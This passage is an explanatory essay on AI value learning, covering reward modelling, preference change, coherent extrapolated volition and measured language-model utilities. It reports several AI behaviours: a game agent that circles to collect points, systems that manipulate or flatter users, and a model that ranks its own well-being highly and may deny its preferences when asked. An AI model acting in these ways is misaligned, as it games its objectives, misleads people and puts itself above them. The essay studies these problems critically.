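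Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study people who learn from distorted experience. Suppose practice goes well for Ana on 80 per cent of evenings and teaching on 60 per cent, but she is a perfectionist who notices only half of her successes. Practice will seem to her to go well on 40 per cent of evenings and teaching on 30 per cent. Another violinist, who sees things accurately, might actually have those success rates. Biechy, Li and colleagues prove that if the two start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, their choices will follow the same pattern forever. Someone who sees only what they do can't beat a coin toss at telling Ana, who needs to be kinder to herself, from the other violinist, who may need a better teacher.

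An observer has a better chance of detecting confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. A person with this bias may stay with a worse option permanently because she explains away each disappointment. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect the bias by arranging a long enough run of bad results. An unbiased person will give up the option, but a biased person who was confident enough at the start will keep choosing it. It is an open question whether an observer could detect the bias just by watching. The test could also require the system to spoil Ana's lessons to find out how she thinks. And the observer must already know what Ana would count as a bad result, which is part of what value learning is supposed to discover.

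Comparisons can mislead because some differences are harder to notice than others. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that people may choose two responses equally often because the responses are equally good, or because one contains a serious flaw that takes effort to find. In effect, β varies from one comparison to another, but a standard reward model treats both cases as a small difference in value.

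This can rank the wrong response first even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose response A is best, B is second and C is worst. A's advantages are subtle, so it beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons and C in another 60 of 100. C is obviously worse than B, so B beats it in 88 of 100. B wins 128 of its 200 comparisons and A wins only 120, so the reward model ranks B first. More comparisons wouldn't change this. Xing also proves that comparisons alone can't separate how good people think the responses are from how much attention they paid and which way they leaned by default.

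To see whether real comparisons fit a single scale, Xing analysed about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. If every model had one score that explained its results, circular patterns would arise only by chance. On Xing's measure, circular patterns made up 4.2 per cent of the differences between models, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where each model had a single score. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it weakens if ties count as half a win for each side. Inattention is one possible cause. Another is that the votes came from many people asking different questions, since a group can produce circular majorities even when each member is consistent.

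Response times might supply some of the missing information. Xing used an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the right answer was known. Some people's choices tracked the true difference six times as closely as others' did. On average, participants took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A slow answer can therefore indicate a close call, which the answer alone can't. But when choosing a career, Ana might hesitate for weeks because so much is at stake, even if the options aren't close.

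### When asking shapes the answer

So far we have assumed that Ana has definite preferences, which her choices reveal imperfectly. But many psychologists and economists think that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite several relevant experiments. In one, by the behavioural economist Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so we can't remove it with a single correction. In another, the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

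These results are compatible with two views. Perhaps people had a price in mind and the irrelevant number distorted their report of it, in which case better questions would bring us closer to the real price. Or perhaps they had no definite price until they were asked for one. The second view is more plausible for unfamiliar choices than for familiar ones. Ana knows she prefers her parents' company to a stranger's, however anyone phrases the question, but she may have no idea how much salary she would give up to play in a slightly better orchestra.

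Comparisons can also make people appear to have a preference when they have none. Suppose Ana can't rank the distant orchestra against teaching near her parents. If she had to choose between them on many questionnaires, she might tick each option half the time. A reward model would then give the two careers equal scores and predict that an extra £500 from the orchestra would make her prefer it, although, as we saw, it might not.

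A constructed preference need not be arbitrary. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about gambles that tempt many of them to violate the independence axiom. The participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Armstrong and Mindermann count this as evidence that people's judgments about rationality are unstable. But Rawls's deliberator is also supposed to change their mind in response to arguments. A system can't tell from people's choices before and after whether they responded to a good argument or to a bad influence, such as the effect of a social security number on a price.

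### From means to ends

Ana will never face most of the situations that matter to her, so even a system that learned perfectly from her choices could not see everything she values in them. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had occasion to show it. He is equally confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, values the same thing, because a scorpion would threaten the cousin's health, which the cousin surely values. De Font-Reaulx thinks an AI system could make the same kind of inference, because people value many things for what they lead to.

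He criticizes inverse reinforcement learning for ignoring this structure. It gives each outcome a single number, which shows how much a person values the outcome but not why. If a system sees a woman getting a flu vaccination, it may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It will then fail to infer that she wants to avoid the flu, or that she would welcome some other protection against it.

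De Font-Reaulx's alternative is to add up an outcome's intrinsic value to the person, *r*, and the difference she expects it to make to other things she values:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

The impact of *o* on *x* is the expected value of *x* happening or not if *o* occurs, minus that expected value if *o* doesn't occur. Suppose Ana values an orchestra post at 10 and not getting one at 0. She thinks her chance is 40 per cent if she practises regularly and 10 per cent if she doesn't. The impact of practising is (10 × 0.4) − (10 × 0.1) = 3. If she also values playing for its own sake at 2, practising is worth 5 to her in total. If she comes to believe that orchestras are closed to her, the impact falls to 0 and practising is worth only 2 to her.

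The system can now predict Ana's attitude to something she has never encountered. Suppose an orchestra starts accepting recorded auditions, and she thinks this would raise her chance from 40 to 60 per cent. She should value the new scheme at 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2. This is an advance on learning each value separately. The same reasoning explains why we can easily predict that people would hate an unprecedented catastrophe, since it would destroy so much that they already care about.

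A system can also work backwards from the means a person chooses to find evidence of her ends. From Miriam's vaccination, de Font-Reaulx infers that she values not having the flu, and from Ana's practising we might infer that she wants an orchestra post. But practising would also be worth 5 to Ana if she loved playing for its own sake and cared nothing for the post, or if she mainly wanted to please her father. To choose between these explanations, the system needs to know what she believes, or to see what she does when the post is no longer available.

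De Font-Reaulx's impacts are causal, so the formula leaves out realizer desires, such as Ana's desire to win the post as a way of playing at the highest level. A more important limit is that the formula needs values of *r* to start from. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's example of a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain. A system that traced Ana's reasons back in this way would eventually reach her love of music and record it as a number. The formula does not make that number right or wrong, and it would work equally well with a different number for Bea. The formula also could not predict a new final value. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may turn out to love it, and we could not predict this from what they already want or from what pineapple leads to.

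## Which preferences should a value-learning system serve?

Suppose researchers solved the problem of inference, so that an AI assistant knew what Ana wants, what she believes and which of her choices are mistakes. It would know that she craves a cigarette most evenings, that she doesn't think cigarettes are worth having, and that she loves music. Its designers would still have to decide which of these facts should guide it.

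*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets for a value-learning system. The table applies each to an evening when Ana, who keeps quitting smoking and starting again, tells the assistant to order cigarettes.

| Target | What the assistant tries to do | What it might do tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Exactly what Ana tells it | Order a thousand cigarettes, since she didn't say how many |
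| Expressed intentions | What she means | Order one packet of her usual brand |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Order a packet every evening before she asks |
| Informed preferences | What she would want it to do if she were rational and informed | Order nicotine gum |
| Interest or well-being | What is best for her | Refuse, and suggest that she call a friend |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this | Order the packet, but refuse to help her smoke around her pupils |

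Almost nobody wants a system that follows instructions literally. Researchers trained one program to maximize its score in a boat-racing game, and it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A system that understood people's intentions would avoid such failures. But Gabriel points out that people can intend foolish or harmful things, and that a fast system may have to act before anyone has formed an intention. Preferences seem more promising because they can cover situations that Ana hasn't thought about.

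### The case for preferences

An assistant that serves Ana's preferences treats her as the person entitled to run her life, so it wouldn't hide the letter inviting her to audition, as her parents did. It could also help both Ana and Bea without its designers having to decide whether music is better than office work. Avoiding that decision matters more for a machine than for a friend, because if one company's theory of the good were mistaken, its assistant would repeat the mistake for everyone who used it. People's choices also give evidence of their preferences, whereas nobody has a comparable way to observe what is worth choosing. Gabriel notes that a system can observe what people choose and respond as they choose it, and that economists have studied such data for decades.

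The economist John Harsanyi provided an argument for extending this approach to groups, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out before criticizing it. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, that the system's do too, and that everyone has the same beliefs. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one option to another, the system does as well. Harsanyi proved that the system must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

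U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Suppose Ana and Bea will only take jobs in the same place, and ask one assistant to decide. On the earlier scales, the orchestra, teaching and the office score 1, 0.7 and 0 for Ana, and 0, 0.6 and 1 for Bea. With a weight of 0.5 each, the totals are 0.5, 0.65 and 0.5, so they should teach. With weights of 0.8 for Ana and 0.2 for Bea, the totals are 0.8, 0.68 and 0.2, so they should join the orchestra.

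The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi defended equal weights by imagining someone who has an equal chance of being each person. But we chose scales from 0 to 1 for convenience, so if we use equal weights, we assume that the difference between the best and worst job matters as much to Ana as to Bea. Chatbot developers make a similar choice, perhaps without noticing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that training a chatbot on many people's comparisons is equivalent to the Borda count, the points system that left Ana's three informed selves tied.

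When a system serves only Ana, respect for her is a good reason not to overrule her, but it isn't a reason to follow her behaviour over her considered opinion of it. After she gave her cigarettes to a friend and told him not to return them, he respected her by refusing when she later asked for them. Serving revealed preferences isn't neutral either, since it gives a craving the same standing as a love of music. Gabriel adds that people have malicious preferences, and preferences about how others should conduct their private lives. And a system that served Mira's revealed preferences would never mention the violin, so her town's old rule would keep shaping her life.

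The argument from evidence is the strongest of the three, but it supports a more modest conclusion. A doctor relies on a patient's temperature but does not treat the patient only to change the thermometer reading. Similarly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preferences as information about people's values but deny that systems should aim to satisfy them. They allow an exception for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or buying groceries, where people already know how they want to balance cost against comfort or quality.

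### Correcting preferences by machine

Informed preferences would avoid many of these problems. However, as Gabriel points out, designers would have to filter the preferences they observe, so they could no longer claim simply to follow the data. If Hume is right, a person's desire to harm themselves or others could also pass through the filter.

We could also require that rational people choose worthwhile ends, which would rule out counting blades of grass at the expense of one's health and friendships. Gabriel is reluctant to build this into a machine, because philosophers disagree about whether reason applies to ends, and those who think it does disagree about which ends it requires. He finds more agreement about well-being, since most people accept that health, security, education and friendship are good for us. But stealing might serve Ana's interests and still be wrong, so he concludes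 that a system also needs moral principles.

Gabriel thinks designers don't have to establish first whether values exist independently of us. In practice, they can only give a system somebody's *beliefs* about value, and this may be worth doing even if no independent values exist, because shared moral beliefs help people cooperate. He therefore thinks the main task is to find a fair way to choose principles when people disagree. This seems right about what designers can do, but the philosophical question still matters, because whether the beliefs we give a system could all be mistaken affects how easy we should make it to change them.

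In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a more ambitious way to correct preferences. A system would study how people make decisions and separate what they want for its own sake from what they believe. It would then replace their false beliefs with true ones, work out what they would want after much longer reflection, and act on the wishes they would then share. If Williams's thirsty man reached for the glass of petrol, thinking it was gin, a system that served his revealed preferences would pass it to him, while Yudkowsky's would give him gin.

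Yudkowsky's proposal resembles Railton's ideal adviser on the scale of humanity, but it has a different purpose. Railton was saying what a person's good *is*, so one clear counterexample would refute him. Yudkowsky was looking for a way to *find out* what a powerful system should do. Such a method can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, and its results are evidence of the right answer rather than what makes it right, just as a positive medical test is evidence of a disease.

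This difference helps with some of the objections to ideal advisers. A definition has to specify which of Ana's possible informed selves has authority, but a method can consult many of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested a kind of parliament. Its members here would be models of Ana that had developed in different ways, and they would vote and trade concessions. Unlike Rosati's adviser, no member would have to appreciate incompatible lives, because each would know only its own. But then no member could compare all the lives from experience. The parliament also doesn't remove Sobel's worry that an adviser used to a near-perfect existence might think a life as limited as Ana's not worth living. Voting wouldn't correct this bias if every member had it.

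People's extrapolated wishes can be evidence of what is worth having only if some things are worth having independently of what people would want. Even then, we need a reason to believe that extrapolation makes people better at detecting those things. If nothing is independently worth having, the extrapolated wishes determine people's good rather than providing evidence of it, and the earlier objections return. A defender can reply that designers need only produce a world that people will be glad to live in, and that a rough method may be enough for this.

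Contingency also limits the method because ideal reasoners may share few wishes for the system to act on. Smith gave up his argument that they would agree. If the informed Ana still wants music and the informed Bea doesn't, the system can let each live as she prefers. But if the coherent Caligula still wants to torture people, the system has to side against him, and extrapolating his wishes doesn't justify doing so.

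### Systems that change what people want

An assistant that talks to Ana every day will probably change some of her preferences, which we have so far treated only as something for it to discover. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's state of mind determines how they rate the system's actions, and those actions affect which state comes next.

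Carroll and colleagues' simplest example is Bob, who would rate being exposed to conspiracy theories at −100. If the system exposes him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each counted as he gives it at the time, loses 100 in the first round and gains 100 in every later one. The total is +100 after three rounds and keeps rising, so the system does best by converting him. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommendation systems trained to maximize clicks over a long period have essentially this objective.

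Using only Bob's initial ratings would protect him if he met the system before his conversion. If he met it afterwards, the system would keep him a conspiracy theorist, and would convert him again if he recovered. Relying on initial ratings can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate every round at −10.

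Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table describes them as they would apply to Ana.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Ana's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | Ana's at the end | Rewards any change that ends in her approval |
| Initial | Ana's at the start | Can lock in her early preferences or make her later self miserable |
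| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her to improve them, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | Ana's at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic | Ana's now, for the next step only | Weakens the system, and can still reward influence that pays off at once |
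| Privileged | Those of one state of mind that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and serving it can still lead her away from it |
| Unanimous | Those of every state of mind she could reach, all of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | May permit only doing nothing |

In their comparison, coherent extrapolated volition is a case of the privileged objective. Training chatbots on human feedback comes close to the final objective, because people rate a response after reading it. Training therefore rewards whatever wins them over, including flattery. Making systems less far-sighted doesn't reliably help, since clickbait attracts clicks immediately and only disappoints people later.

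Each of the eight objectives either risks influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be much use. Better mathematics is unlikely to change this, because the same formal structure can describe both good and bad influence, as Carroll and colleagues show. If we replace Bob with a child who resents her first violin lesson and comes to love playing, all the numbers can stay the same. We approve of the lessons because of what we think about music and how children should learn it.

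The problem resembles the dispute between Parfit's nobleman and his older self, except that the system helps determine who the older self will be. Pettigrew's weighted average doesn't solve it, because as long as Ana's future selves have some weight, the system can raise the average by turning her into someone delighted by small things.

### Coherent preferences in language models

Human preferences are so changeable that one might hope AI systems will develop steadier ones, and that the consistency of these preferences will be a sign of their quality. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how consistent language models' preferences are. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and required 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question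 in both orders and combined the answers, to allow for a bias towards whichever option came first.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models had cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes. Choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of them. A single scale of utility also predicted the answers of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. The larger models came closer to ranking gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, by their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

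These preferences were often not ones that anybody would choose to give a machine. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is a number of lives. If *a* is 1 for two countries, but *b* is 2.3 higher for one of them, then one life there counts for as much as ten in the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. By calculations of this kind, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued about ten American lives the same as one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly, so they show up only across many comparisons.

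There are reasons to be careful about these results. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" has no way to mark two outcomes as incomparable, so decisive answers are poor evidence that it can rank everything. The open questions tested what models write about a choice, not what they do when they can act. GPT-4o was also inconsistent in a way that matters for planning. Its preferences between money now and money later followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first few months of delay and slowly after that. An agent like this may prefer $1,000 today to $1,100 next month, but prefer the $1,100 if both payments are a year further off. It would then switch to the $1,000 as the date approached, much as Ana changes her mind between morning and night.

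Even perfect consistency wouldn't count in favour of these preferences. A model that valued ten Japanese lives the same as one American life could have just as few circular preferences and satisfy the same axioms. The example of the coherent Caligula showed that consistent preferences can in principle be objectionable, and the measurements here are of a real system whose preferences are fairly orderly and plainly objectionable.

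Mazeika and colleagues also found that the preferences of different models become more alike as the models become more capable, which resembles the convergence Smith once hoped for among rational agents. They suspect that the cause is overlapping training data. If so, the agreement is no better evidence than several newspapers carrying the same agency report. We could learn something about what is worth preferring from the models' agreement only if we knew that they had reached their preferences independently and by good reasoning.

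As a remedy, Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly. They used census data to create profiles of imaginary Americans, collected the preferences these citizens would express, and retrained a model to match them. They report that the retraining reduced the model's political bias, including in situations it wasn't trained on. If the new preferences are better, it is because a representative group that has discussed the issues can decide them more legitimately than an accident of training can, not because the preferences are more coherent.

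### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also look to agreement among people, but on how a system should behave rather than on which outcomes are best. They think a system should follow norms that suit its role, so a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road and an assistant should meet the standards for a good assistant. They argue that developers already do something like this, though they call it something else. When people compare a chatbot's responses during training, developers usually ask them which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they personally enjoy more.

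On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows exactly what Ana wants. If she can't rank the distant orchestra against teaching near her parents, it helps her understand both and leaves the decision to her, without pretending that one is better. It gives her values priority over a passing request, so it might remind her tonight of what she decided in January. It lets her values change through reflection and experience without steering them, and it refuses to help her harm other people.

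This deals well with some kinds of contingency. The norms don't rank a life in music against a life in an office, so it doesn't matter that Ana and Bea could each have wanted what the other wants. But a standard for assistants, like Rawls's standard for spies, applies to a kind of thing, and someone can be good in a role that nobody ought to fill. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore need an argument for the norms themselves. They appeal to what the people affected have agreed to, or would agree to if the terms were fair.

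Agreement on norms has practical advantages over adding up everyone's preferences. People who disagree about almost everything can still agree that assistants shouldn't help anyone commit fraud. Where one person's use of a system hardly affects others, people don't need to agree, since each can use a different system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow for unequal votes. For instance, even if most users enjoyed a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, the writers whose stories it copies might have a veto.

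Actual agreements, however, reflect who has power. Mira's town might have agreed that no assistant should teach girls an instrument, and Mira might have agreed too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that fair terms are ones nobody could reasonably reject, and that a girl could reasonably reject these. That is a good reply, but it means that what the town accepts no longer settles the question. We have to decide which objections are reasonable, and this depends partly on how much a person loses if she never has the chance to play.

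### Values with reasons attached

A system needs more information than who prefers what to judge whether an objection is reasonable. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want systems to represent why people hold their values and how those values fit together. The title refers to their view that we have to align institutions along with AI systems. For example, a person may join a social network to find friendship, but the company measures daily users and its investors look at revenue, so the people making decisions learn little about what that person wanted.

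Edelman and colleagues argue that no amount of filtering will make preferences good enough. If we disregard choices that people make under distorting conditions, we have to say which conditions distort, and we can't tell from Ana's preferences alone whether eleven at night is one of them. They also argue that writing values down as text isn't enough. A student may ask a chatbot that has to "be helpful" for the answers to a take-home exam. The instruction doesn't settle whether answering, refusing or explaining the ideas behind the questions would help the student most.

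They describe four ways to give values more structure. The first is to restrict what counts as a value, for instance by excluding things people want only as a means, such as wealth. The other three are to require a value or norm to have a place in people's actual practices, to serve some basic function such as making cooperation possible, or to improve on an earlier one, perhaps by accounting for something the earlier one overlooked.

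One existing method combines several of these ideas. In the main example, researchers asked people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about what they would attend to when choosing a response. Some participants first wanted to quote the Bible, but came to focus on whether the girl could talk to mentors she trusted or connect the decision with her own faith. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one of these values to another would have become wiser, and the researchers combined the judgments into a map of which values people considered wiser in which situations. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't ranked highest.

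This improves on a list of preferences. Such a system could record that Ana practises because of what she finds beautiful in the music, and that she can give no similar reason for her craving. It could therefore treat the two differently even on evenings when the craving is stronger. It could also describe the rejection of slavery as the correction of a mistake, whereas a ranking of preferences would show only that people's preferences had changed.

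Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to a grammar, which limits the form of what people say but not the content. The comparison is too modest, because their models are also supposed to separate values from addictions and passing fashions, and improvements from decline. That requires a view of what is worth caring about, which a grammar doesn't need because it doesn't separate wise sentences from foolish ones. The interview participants supplied that view, and 89 per cent approval shows that they accepted the procedure, not that they were right about wisdom. People in Mira's town, for example, might have judged that a girl became wiser when she stopped wanting to play.

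Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical. They also leave open the problem Carroll and colleagues raised of how to tell whether an assistant is helping someone think or subtly manipulating them. But recording reasons does make a town's mistakes easier to challenge. If the neighbours said Mira was wiser because girls can't appreciate music, she could learn to play and show them they were wrong.
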